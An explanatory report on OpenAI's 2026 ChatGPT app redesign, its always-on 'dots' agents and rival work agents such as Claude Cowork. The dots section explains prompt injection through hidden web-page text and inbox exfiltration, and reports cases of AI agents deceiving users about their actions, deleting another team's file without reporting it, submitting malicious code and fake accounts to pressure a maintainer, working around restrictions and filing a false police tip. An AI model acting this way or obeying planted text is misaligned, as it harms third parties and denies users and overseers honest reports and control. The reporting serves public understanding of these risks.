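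The switch didn't always go as described. John Gruber, who writes the Apple-focused blog Daring Fireball, ran the installer and found his old app in the Trash and no Classic app, according to a collection of reactions titled *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* (2026). A user in an OpenAI forum thread, *Chat mode missing in the new ChatGPT macOS app (26.707.31428)* (2026), also ended up without Classic. TidBITS's *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice* explained how to get Classic back with a command-line installer or save the ChatGPT website as an app instead.

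The new app's main menu offered "ChatGPT Work" and "ChatGPT Codex" but no plain ChatGPT. Siegler wrote in *The ChatGPT "Super App" Sort of Super Sucks* that chat was an item in the sidebar, below "New task", "Scheduled" and "Plugins", and that clicking it opened a box at the bottom of the window. 9to5Mac reported that the box gave no access to users' existing conversations or to Projects, the folders in which people group related chats. Those conversations were still on the website.

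The website, by contrast, opened in Chat, with Work beside it and no Codex. On July 9, OpenAI stopped letting people start or join group chats on the website and on phones, though existing group chats kept working for the time being.

### Names, histories, missing functions and size

Siegler had written about the "chat is dead" story in June but still found the new app confusing. He thought "ChatGPT Work" was a version sold to companies, because the name suggests an office. He eventually found that he could type an ordinary question into the box for new tasks and get an ordinary answer, so the difference between a task and a chat was partly in the label. The analyst Benedict Evans asked how projects, tasks and chats differed, and why only chats got a floating window.

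Gruber objected mainly to the renaming. The phone app was still the old ChatGPT, so the same name now referred to a simple program on a phone and a far more complicated one on a Mac. He wanted OpenAI to leave ChatGPT alone and rename Codex "ChatGPT Codex".

Conversations were also split between devices. A report started in Work on the website did not appear in Work on the desktop, and one started on the desktop stayed on that computer. Gruber (2026) quoted the OpenAI help page explaining this and said the page read more like a critic's review than a guide.

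The app also lacked temporary chats, which ChatGPT keeps out of a user's history, and GPT-Live, the voice model that OpenAI had released the day before. To delete a chat, users had to archive it, find the archive and delete the chat there.

The old Mac app took up 159 MB and the new one 1.5 GB, according to Daring Fireball's *Today’s the Day OpenAI Fucked Up the ChatGPT Mac App* (2026). One reason is that OpenAI had written the old app specifically for the Mac, while the new one used Electron, a toolkit that packages a web app with its own copy of a browser engine. Electron lets a company use much of the same code on Mac and Windows, but the apps tend to be large and often use more memory.

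Users disagreed about the new app's speed. The developer Tony Arnold said it was slow and used a lot of memory. Several commenters on *ChatGPT Work and ChatGPT Classic* said it responded faster than the old one, and another listed long-standing faults in Classic, including memory use that kept growing for days. None of them published measurements.

### The case for one app

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for merging its apps. In a March memo quoted by Harvey, Fidji Simo blamed fragmentation for "making it harder to hit the quality bar we want". With one desktop app, the company can fix a problem once, and chatbot users who have never heard of Codex can find an agent without installing anything.

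Andrew Ambrosino called the release only "the start of the superapp". He told Big Technology that launching after Anthropic could be an advantage, because OpenAI had seen how such a product should work. Siegler thought OpenAI had copied Anthropic's Claude app too closely, though Claude, unlike OpenAI's app, opened in chat.

The June plan was to let the models infer what people want, but Ambrosino said people have to choose a mode because OpenAI often can't tell. The two positions are compatible if the inference was meant for a later version, but the difficulty he described is real. "Compare our three suppliers" could be a request for a paragraph or for a spreadsheet that takes twenty minutes to build. If the app wrongly chooses Work, the user waits and loses some of their usage allowance, whereas a wrong choice of Chat quickly gives them a thin answer that they can ask to expand.

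This is a good reason for a switch between Chat and Work, but a weaker one for a switch between Work and Codex, which Ambrosino himself says can do the same things. A better reason for separating those two is that programmers want to see technical details that would only distract an accountant. Siegler suspected that OpenAI kept Codex separate to avoid annoying developers.

### What OpenAI restored a week later

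OpenAI updated the app on July 16. Thibault Sottiaux wrote in a post that the company "didn't get [it] totally quite right on the first try" (quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*).

The main menu now switched between ChatGPT and Codex, and ChatGPT had two tabs, Chat and Work. The app opened in Chat with the words "Message ChatGPT", as Siegler, in *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT ChatGPT Again*, noted with relief. Temporary chats and Projects came back, and Chat and Work conversations appeared together in one list. OpenAI's release notes and the help page that Gruber quoted show how the histories changed:

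| Where a conversation took place | July 9 | July 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Existing history missing from the desktop app | In the desktop sidebar |
| Work on the web or a phone | Missing from the desktop app | Also in the desktop app |
| Work in the desktop app | Only on that computer | On all devices if it ran in the cloud, otherwise only on that computer |
| Codex in the desktop app | On that computer, though a phone could open some tasks remotely | Unchanged |

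OpenAI did not go back to separate apps or to a native Mac app. It also kept the names, including ChatGPT Classic. On July 23, it added voice to Work and Codex in the desktop app.

Siegler gave OpenAI credit for acting quickly, but Gruber gave it very little. In *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (Daring Fireball, 2026), he compared hiding chat in ChatGPT to removing text editing from TextEdit, Apple's basic word processor, and called restoring chat the least OpenAI could do. He still saw no reason to use the new app instead of Classic.

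### Demand for chat or a poor rollout?

Any update that hid years of conversations would have caused much of this anger. One forum user wrote, "I am not opposed to Work or Codex," but objected to losing a familiar way of working. Codex users were also unhappy, although they had lost no chat feature. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith resented finding his Codex app renamed and wanted to keep his chats separate from his work.

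OpenAI added the same agent to the ChatGPT website on the same day but kept chat in first place there. Siegler found that version cleaner and more straightforward, and most of the complaints were about the desktop app. People therefore seem to have objected more to what OpenAI did to chat than to the arrival of Work. The comparison is imperfect, because the desktop app had also changed its name, its technology and its access to old conversations, while on the web OpenAI at first gave Work only to some paying customers.

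OpenAI's response is the best evidence that users wanted chat. It could have restored the missing conversations and kept Work as the opening screen, but it also made the app open in chat for people who came from ChatGPT. This was the obvious choice, since the app already opened in Codex for people who came from Codex, but OpenAI made the change only after a week of complaints.

Gruber argued more broadly that ChatGPT had a billion users and Codex only a few million because ChatGPT was simple and built around one idea. He added that giving Codex the ChatGPT name would not change this. Simplicity probably helped, but it is impossible to tell how much from the user counts, because ChatGPT was also more than two years older and useful to almost anyone, while Codex began as a tool for programmers.

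A backlash is also a poor guide to whether a product will succeed. Siegler cited Facebook's News Feed, which users hated at first but which became one of the company's best decisions. He also cited Qwikster, the separate DVD-by-mail service that Netflix announced in 2011 and quickly abandoned, although Netflix was right that streaming would replace DVDs. Siegler thought OpenAI might likewise be right too early. Neither example shows that OpenAI was right, since many unpopular redesigns are bad.

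The July episode was mostly a poor rollout. It is evidence against the idea that chat could become a minor feature of ChatGPT in 2026, at least for desktop users. It is only weak evidence against agents, and the combined number of Codex and Work users grew quickly in the same weeks. The complaints came from bloggers and forum users, many of them on Macs, so they can't be used to estimate how many people went back to Classic or gave up on the app.

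### Chat after July, and Intelligent UI

In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider in Chat that controls how much thought goes into an answer. Siegler had called a similar slider the only nice thing about the July app.

Voice use of ChatGPT had also almost doubled since July, according to a November 10 entry in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. OpenAI gave no absolute number. In the meantime, it had made it possible to give agents tasks by voice, so some of the growth may have come from that rather than from conversation.

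The biggest change to chat came on October 7 with GPT-6 and a feature called Intelligent UI (user interface). Until then, most answers were text. With Intelligent UI, an answer can also contain a diagram, a side-by-side comparison or a small working tool such as a calculator or a game.

Suppose four friends want to split a $184 restaurant bill that includes $48 of wine, and one of them did not drink (an invented example):

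1. One of them describes the bill in an ordinary message. She does not have to ask for a calculator.
2. The model chooses a format. It could write two sentences, but people often change their minds about the tip, so a bill splitter is more useful.
3. ChatGPT can start answering before it has finished thinking or using tools, and add the rest as it becomes ready.
4. The bill splitter appears in the conversation. The food comes to $34 each and the wine to $16 for each of the three drinkers. With a tip rate of *t*, the non-drinker owes 34(1 + *t*) and each of the others owes 50(1 + *t*), which is $40.80 and $60 at 20%.
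5. If the friends settle on 15%, she changes the tip in the bill splitter and reads off $39.10 and $57.50. In a text-only chat, she would have to send another message.

OpenAI first released the feature to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts, which use a model called GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users, who use GPT-6 Luna, began getting it the next day. The feature does not work with Pro reasoning, the slowest and most thorough setting. OpenAI released it for the Chat tab and did not change the models in Work and Codex.

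Intelligent UI makes ChatGPT less dependent on typed text but doesn't make it an agent. The friends get a better answer but still pay the bill themselves. The feature is a modest version of what OpenAI promised in June, because the model works out which format the user needs. A wrong guess does little harm, since the user can ignore an unnecessary chart.

In September, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from switching automatically between quick answers and slower reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, who then had to select the slower option themselves. Users also still had to choose between the separate Chat and Work tabs.

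### The December phone layout

The phone app kept its old design in July. In November, OpenAI began testing a new one with adult Pro subscribers who had a dot or could create one, and with a small share of Plus users, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI змінює ChatGPT на смартфонах* (2026). The test excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and South Korea. Testers could switch back to the old design in the settings.

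At the start of December, OpenAI extended the layout to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. Qureshi (2026) explained in *ChatGPT’s Redesigned App Lands on iPhone Duo as Dots Assistants Expand* that a bar at the bottom of the screen has a Home tab for starting and finding chats, and a More tab for features such as Projects and Images. Subscribers with access to dots also get a tab for them. Users can add Codex to the bar by opening More, holding down the Codex icon and choosing "Pin to tab bar", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got a mobile makeover*. The iPad and the iPhone SE kept the old design.

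Washenko (2026), in *How to access the redesigned ChatGPT app*, described the new look as built around personal agents. That is true of the separate tab for dots, but the Home tab is for chat. OpenAI had made agents easy to see while still letting people ask questions without going through them, much as it had done on the website in July.

Users complained again, though about smaller things. *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved the "New chat" button from the corner of the screen into a menu. In July, users could not find their Projects in the desktop app. Now the chats inside Projects also appeared in the main history, with no obvious way to hide them, and the Projects had lost the colored icons that helped people tell them apart.

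Some users said the app kept undoing their choice of model. Others were stuck in Work, without regular or temporary chats, apparently because of a bug rather than a decision to hide chat. The setting for returning to the old design also disappeared for some people after the December update.

Justin Bleuel of OpenAI responded on December 7 by showing three other ways to start a chat and hinting that the button might return. A support representative offered to pass on requests for colored icons and a history filter, but had no date for either.

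## Dots, always-on agents, and the risks of acting unsupervised

A dot is an agent in ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations and can act before its user asks. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026, on its more expensive plans, and brought them to the $20-a-month Plus plan on December 2. Most early reviewers found theirs useful, though one thought his was too buggy to recommend. The features that make a dot useful also make it risky, because it can read private messages, take in text written by strangers and act in other services while nobody is watching. OpenAI's newest models rarely cheated in an independent test, but the test did not use dots.

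### How a dot differs from a chat or a Work task

In *ChatGPT Dots*, Hoeijmakers (2026) writes that he read OpenAI's email about dots several times and struggled to see what was new. He already had AI tools that could use his documents and calendar and run recurring jobs. After a few days with a dot, he described the change as one "from conversations to responsibilities".

His confusion is understandable, because ChatGPT Work could already repeat a job every month or start one when an email arrived. But with a dot, the user sets a goal and some limits, and the model works out what to check and whether anything needs doing, whereas a user scheduling a task in Work decides in advance what it should check and what it should do with the result.

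| | Chat | Work task | Dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A message | A request, a schedule or a chosen event | A standing goal, or something the dot notices |
| When it ends | With the answer | With the finished file or action | When the user removes the responsibility |
| Where it runs | OpenAI's cloud | OpenAI's cloud or the user's computer | Its own computer in the cloud, plus the user's Mac if the user allows it |

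*OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that a dot has its own computer, a virtual Linux machine. At first the dot can use only that machine, and it asks for access to other tools as tasks require them. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins, and that people can reach the same dot from ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. A dot can also start and manage separate ChatGPT or Codex threads for bigger jobs. It draws on what ChatGPT remembers about the user, so the user doesn't have to explain everything again.

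Noticing things unprompted is harder than following a schedule, because most messages in an inbox need no action. In an invented example, a dot monitors 200 messages a day, of which one matters. If it catches that one 95% of the time and wrongly flags 3% of the rest, it raises about six false alarms for every useful alert. If it wrongly flags only 0.5%, it raises about one. Users can therefore trust a dot's alerts only if it very rarely flags unimportant messages.

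### Watching an internet bill

A dot could watch someone's internet bill, flag a price rise and look for a better deal, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. With invented details, it might go like this:

1. A subscriber connects her email and tells the dot to keep her internet bill down without making her connection slower. She adds that it must not change anything without asking.
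2. In December a bill arrives for $85. The dot finds last month's bill, which was $65, and reads in the small print that a promotional price has ended.
3. It opens the browser on its cloud computer and looks for plans at her address. If it needs to see her current contract, she can let it fill in a login that she has saved in 1Password or ChatGPT's Password Manager.
4. It finds a plan with the same speed for $60 a month and a $50 installation fee. Over *m* months, switching saves *m*(85 − 60) − 50 dollars. That is $250 in the first year, and the new plan pays for itself after two months.
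5. It sends her the comparison and asks whether to go ahead. Until she replies, nothing about her contract changes.
6. If she agrees, it fills in the order form. It asks again before paying, since users approve every purchase that a dot makes with ChatGPT Wallet.
7. It notes when the new promotional price ends, so that it can start looking again in time.

A chatbot could do the comparison in step 4, but she would first have to notice the higher bill herself, and a price rise on an automatic payment is easy to miss. The dot helps mainly by detecting the rise for her. Most of the risk is in step 6, where a mistake could leave her paying for two contracts.

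Keverenge also mentions that a dot can check apartment listings against a budget and a list of requirements, or notice that a recent purchase has gone on sale and ask before requesting a refund of the difference. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among the tasks that OpenAI suggested. Many of these tasks resemble Operator's errands, but nobody has to watch the dot do them.

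### From Pro to Plus, and to Europe

OpenAI announced dots at DevDay, its annual conference for developers. The release notes that OpenAI published that day, together with the December coverage, show how access widened:

| Date | Who could use a dot |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2026 | Adults with Pro or Business Premium accounts in supported markets, in a gradual rollout. Enterprise customers could turn on a beta version. |
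| November 2026 | Some Plus subscribers, as a test |
| December 2, 2026 | Plus subscribers, at no extra cost. Plus and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. |
| January 13, 2027 (planned) | Enterprise workspaces, where dots will be on by default |

A personal account with a dot therefore cost at least $100 a month at launch, the price of the cheapest Pro plan. Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots need a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. In December, OpenAI credited greater efficiency for the wider release. Samir Ahmed, who led the work on dots, said OpenAI's researchers had made the models more capable and able to do more with fewer tokens.

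The explanation is plausible, because one request to a dot can set off a lot of work. A dot that checks apartment listings every hour runs 720 times in 30 days. Assuming, for illustration, 20,000 tokens per check and 5,000 per chatbot answer, those checks use 14.4 million tokens, as many as 2,880 chatbot answers. For the first month, OpenAI did not count a dot's work against users' allowances, so it paid for all of that work itself. Voorhees left DevDay with the impression that OpenAI also limited each user to one dot mainly to avoid running out of servers.

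Subscribers in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland waited nine weeks because regulatory approvals took longer there, Ortiz reported. In September, Enterprise administrators had to turn dots on, but from mid-January dots will be on by default.

Free users still have no dots. Altman told reporters at DevDay to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta's Muse, a rival agent, was already free, and Keverenge pointed out in December that it could also watch eBay listings or flag missed emails. She thought a dot made more sense for people who already did much of their work in ChatGPT.

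### What reviewers liked and disliked

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, named his dot Kicker and was more impressed with it than with the other new agents. It turned down a radio request that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy. To help with a form from an insurance broker, it found the lease, looked things up on city websites and checked budget documents. The form best shows how the dot differs from a chatbot, which would have needed Newton to collect that information first.

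The most useful criticism in *Vibe Check* came from Shipper (2026), who tested a dot for a few days before the launch. When he was moving a flight, the dot warned him that the new time would clash with an unread meeting request in Slack. But it dropped messages, had trouble with permissions and often failed to connect to the browser in the app. He and the dot both got confused about whether it should work on its own computer, in his browser or in a separate thread. He called it too buggy to recommend and told most readers to wait a week or two. Even so, he found himself turning to the dot before starting a new Codex thread.

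Voorhees was happier. He thought the dot's requests for access came at a natural pace and let him get comfortable with giving it more. He complained that having only one dot puts work and personal matters in the same long conversation, which ChatGPT's search doesn't cover. The dot can also connect to only one Mac at a time, which is awkward for him because he has three. OpenAI told him that it planned to allow more than one dot.

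Ortiz had been sceptical of agents and rarely found them helpful. She tapped the Dots tab on her phone out of curiosity, gave the dot no further input and began getting notifications that she said amazed her. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* also praises what a dot does without being asked.

Ortiz's experience is relevant to the failure of OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, which people stopped using in 2025 partly because they didn't know what to ask it to do. A dot can suggest tasks, which removes that obstacle for anyone willing to connect an inbox. It is also encouraging that Shipper kept using his dot despite its faults. But these reviewers are journalists and business owners with crowded inboxes, and they had used their dots for days or weeks. They did not count how often a dot missed something or flagged something trivial. A dot has much less to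 find for someone who gets six personal emails a day.

### How planted text can steer an agent

Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file to make an agent follow an outsider's instructions. When the dot compares internet plans, for example, one provider's page might contain a line in white text on a white background telling AI assistants to list its plan first. The subscriber wouldn't see this line, but the dot may read it along with the prices. If the model treats it as an instruction, the dot will list that plan first even though another one costs $5 less.

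This can happen because the agent loop puts the user's request and the contents of the web page into the same prompt. Developers label the different parts and train models to ignore instructions that appear in the wrong part. But this is learned behavior, and it can fail when somebody words the planted text cleverly.

Asking for the subscriber's approval would not necessarily help in this case. She would see a sensible-looking plan at a reasonable price, and she would have to repeat the comparison herself to find out that the dot had left out a better plan.

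Prompt injection is more serious when the agent can both read private data and send it out. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a single hidden instruction can pull data from a connected inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*. In its advice to administrators, OpenAI distinguishes between actions that read from an app and actions that write to it. Reading a calendar shows its contents to the agent without sending them to anyone, while writing somewhere outsiders can see could pass them on. A dot that could only read, or only write to places its owner controls, would be a much poorer target, but it also couldn't reply to other people, such as a bookkeeper.

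OpenAI offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services. It restricts the routes by which data could leave rather than trying to recognise the planted text, so a successful injection has fewer ways to send data out. Large organisations got it in February 2026, and people with personal accounts began getting it in June. Administrators can choose which apps, and which actions within them, stay available, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. This is a sound approach for a lawyer or an activist with a lot to lose, but few dot users are likely to accept such restrictions, because most set up a dot so that it can reach other services.

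Always-on agents also give attackers more chances. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from a security startup, includes contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards, with both planted instructions and direct requests. In a contest in November 2026, the hardest of 24 models to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, which gave way in 0.3% of attempts. The easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, gave way in 11.4%. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. An attacker can't put 230 messages in front of somebody who only occasionally pastes text into a chatbot, but could email them to a dot that reads every message. (The contest did not test dots, and in practice a spam filter would stop many of those emails.)

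OpenAI's design for texting closes off one such route, because each dot exchanges texts only with its owner. Some Pro subscribers in the United States have been able to text their dots since October 28. OpenAI said it had tested the system's defences extensively, using its own models and outside security firms, but its announcement gave no results. Email will be harder to protect. OpenAI plans to give dots their own addresses so that people can copy them into threads, for example to schedule a meeting, and anyone else in the thread can write something the dot will read.

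### Mistakes without an attacker

The internet bill task could also go wrong without any malicious text. Suppose the subscriber's current contract has a $300 fee for leaving early and the dot overlooks it. The $250 she expected to save in the first year becomes a $50 loss. Or the dot might apply "without making my connection slower" only to download speed, when she works from home and cares about upload speed. A stronger model won't necessarily avoid such misreadings, as Poeltl and colleagues found in their spreadsheet tests.

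Unlike a single task, a standing goal can go out of date. If she writes in October that cost matters most, and starts a job in March that depends on video calls, the dot may still be looking for the cheapest plan in April. With a Work task, she would describe what she wants each time and probably mention the new job, but with a dot she has to remember that she once gave the instruction. The app lists what the dot is working on and monitoring, and she can delete tasks there, but only if she thinks to look.

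Private information can also reach the wrong person by accident. A dot with one memory for everything may have read in someone's email that he has a job interview on Thursday. If a colleague asks on Slack whether he can meet that day, the dot might draft a reply that mentions the interview. The reply would be accurate, and the dot would have had permission to read both messages, but it would have failed to keep two parts of his life separate. Voorhees wanted several dots for tidiness, but separate dots for home and work could also prevent this kind of leak if they did not share a memory.

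Newton's radio request is a milder case. If a dot misjudges which of two appointments matters more, its owner loses an opportunity and may never find out.

### OpenAI's safeguards and the model it held back

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several safeguards. Each dot works in its own protected workspace. Users can set Custom Rules for what it may do alone, and a separate check, similar to Auto-review for Codex, runs before it acts. In December, OpenAI added a view of background work where users can stop or redirect a task.

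What should a user let a dot do alone? Suppose it gets a certain kind of action wrong with probability *e*, a mistake costs *L*, and checking the action costs the user *c* in time and attention. If checking would catch the mistake, it is worthwhile when

*eL* > *c*.

At a 1% error rate, archiving a newsletter has an average cost of one cent if losing it would cost the user $1, which doesn't justify even a few seconds of checking. An internet contract that could lose the user $300 has an average cost of $3, which easily justifies a minute's reading. But users don't know the error rate. They have to estimate it from the dot's past performance, and most of what they know about that comes from the dot itself.

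This makes honest reporting especially important in an agent that works out of sight. On September 28, the day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Newton describes the model as scrapped, while TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) calls it delayed. A dot with this fault could report that it had cancelled the old internet contract when it hadn't, and the subscriber would find out only when the next bill arrived.

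Altman and other executives stressed at DevDay that dots would run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is much better aligned. OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the problem, disclosing it and holding back the model just before a big launch. However, "much better" is relative to a model that OpenAI considered unfit for release, so it is not a high standard. *LifeVal* found that GPT-6 Astra more often left actions undone or reported that it couldn't find something. Missed actions are frustrating, but both failures are less harmful than deception, and an honest report of failure lets the user finish the job.

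### Tests of cheating and unintended actions

Gray Swan's tracker, launched at the start of December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

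Gray Swan calculates each model's share of runs with cheating, averaged over the 25 scenarios. It tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

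The gap between the top and the bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, and Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The order at the top is less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from a single scenario in which it cheated once in five runs.

For someone with a dot, the result is encouraging but indirect. It shows that a model can work through varied tasks and rarely take a dishonest shortcut, so cheating is not inevitable when people use agents. But dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, two versions before the model tested, and OpenAI had found serious deception in the version between them. The test also counts only cheating, so an agent that overlooked a $300 fee by mistake would still get a perfect score.

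Agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions on the real internet during a British safety evaluation, Stokel-Walker reported in August 2026 in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) analysed a July case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

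When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. But when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Asking an agent how it would behave is therefore a poor way to decide how much access to give it. The attack rate can't be applied to dots, because this was a test of hacking skills with the model's cyber safeguards turned off, and newer Claude models attacked less.

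Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers work closer to everyday use. The company disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Someone with a dot can't do the same, because the dot needs the internet for almost everything it does.

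The report lists incidents without giving a rate per task, so it can't show how likely such an action is in ordinary use. But it shows that these actions can happen without an attacker, even at a company with far more expertise in monitoring agents than any subscriber has. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. By the time Fortune and The Business Times reported on the case in October, the police had complained that Anthropic took two months to detect the tip and tell them about it.

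## Claude Code, Claude Cowork and other rival work agents

Anthropic sold a chatbot, a coding agent and an office agent in one app almost six months before OpenAI did. OpenAI copied much of this setup and offered it to more people, including free users. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though its growth had slowed and it made an operating loss. Little of that revenue seems to come from office workers who don't write code, so Anthropic's success is better evidence for coding agents than for agents in general.

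### From Claude Code to Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, two months before Codex. As the research firm Sacra describes it, Claude Code works much like Codex. Anthropic's showpiece in its October 2026 filing to go public was a Mars drive by the Perseverance rover, whose navigation commands NASA engineers had planned and written with Claude Code, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

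Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026), its launch post for the office version of Claude Code, that developers soon used Claude Code for "almost everything else" as well. The office version, Claude Cowork, does the same kind of work without a command line. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it appeared on January 12, 2026, for Mac users on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic added it to the cheaper Pro plan four days later, released it for Windows in February, and dropped the "preview" label in April.

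The dates in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's announcements show who was first with what:

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Office agent based on the coding agent | January 12, 2026 | July 9, 2026 |
| Computer use in the desktop agent | March 23, 2026 | April 2026 |
| Office agent on the web and phones | July 7, 2026 | July 9, 2026 |
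| Always-on agent | October 21, 2026 (Claude Duet, a preview) | September 29, 2026 (dots) |

OpenAI had tried general-purpose agents before Cowork, with Operator and ChatGPT agent, but Anthropic started from a coding agent that people already relied on.

### How Cowork handles a folder of receipts

One of Anthropic's suggested uses is turning a folder of receipts into an expense report. Suppose a consultant comes home from a trade fair with 40 photographed receipts. With invented details, and following Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, it might go like this:

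1. She connects the folder in Claude's desktop app and asks for a spreadsheet with totals by category. She adds that her employer pays at most $60 a day for meals.
2. Claude writes a plan and splits up the job. Several sub-agents, each working on its own part, can read batches of receipts at the same time.
3. It runs its code on Anthropic's servers and reaches the folder through the desktop app. If she closes her laptop, Claude can continue with what it already has, but it can't open any more receipts.
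4. She can follow the work and correct it. If Claude can't tell whether a dinner was private, it asks, and the question can reach her phone.
5. If it finds duplicate photos and wants to delete them permanently, it has to get her permission.
6. It returns an Excel file with working formulas, so she can change a category and see the totals update.

The first version of Claude Cowork worked on the user's own computer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, it ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the code from the rest of the system. Anthropic later moved the work to the cloud, so people could start a task on a laptop and finish it on a phone, and scheduled tasks could run with every device off.

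### Cowork and ChatGPT Work side by side

By late 2026 the two products did mostly the same things. Both could make spreadsheets, slides and documents, connect to services such as Slack, repeat tasks on a schedule and operate a computer.

| | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Paid plans only | All plans, including Free, in the desktop app |
| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud, with access to the user's computer through the desktop app | OpenAI's cloud or the user's computer |
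| Where it operates websites | In a browser on the user's computer | In a cloud browser or on the user's computer |
| Approvals | Manual, Auto or Skip mode | Asks before consequential actions, and a second model can decide some requests |
| Opening screen | One message box for questions and tasks, on accounts that have the new design | Chat, with Work in a separate tab |

ChatGPT Work can fill in a form on an insurer's website while the user's laptop is off, but Cowork needs the laptop on and the desktop app or Chrome open to do the same. People who don't want an agent signed in to their accounts from a remote computer may still prefer Anthropic's approach. Cowork's built-in browser also shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*.

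Anthropic and OpenAI have reached a similar compromise on approvals. In Manual mode, Cowork asks the user before it acts. In Auto mode, an automated check blocks actions it judges unsafe, much like OpenAI's Auto-review. Skip mode has no automatic check. Anthropic is making Auto the default on most paid plans and keeping Manual for Enterprise customers. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude still asks before certain costly or irreversible steps, such as a purchase.

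Users can also set permissions for each connected tool, and these interact with the modes in ways people may not expect. If the consultant sets her email tool to "Always allow", Auto mode stops checking what Claude does with it, except for actions the tool's maker has marked as destructive. "Always ask" covers only the tool she chose, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

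### Why Anthropic concentrated on work

Anthropic described Cowork as a shift from conversation to delegation five months before anyone at OpenAI was quoted saying that chat was dead. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports the company's response to complaints about "workslop", AI output so full of mistakes that correcting it takes longer than doing the job. Anthropic said that Cowork shares its architecture with Claude Code, which engineers would not trust if its output needed constant cleanup.

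This argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers also have software tests to catch a coding agent's mistakes, and there is usually no equivalent test for an expense report.

Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* reports that the vast majority of Cowork use comes from outside engineering teams. People in operations, marketing, finance and law were giving Claude the tasks around their main work, such as project updates and slides for colleagues, and doing the main work themselves. That is a sensible way to use an agent that makes mistakes, but it means a company can have many Cowork users and still delegate little of its important work.

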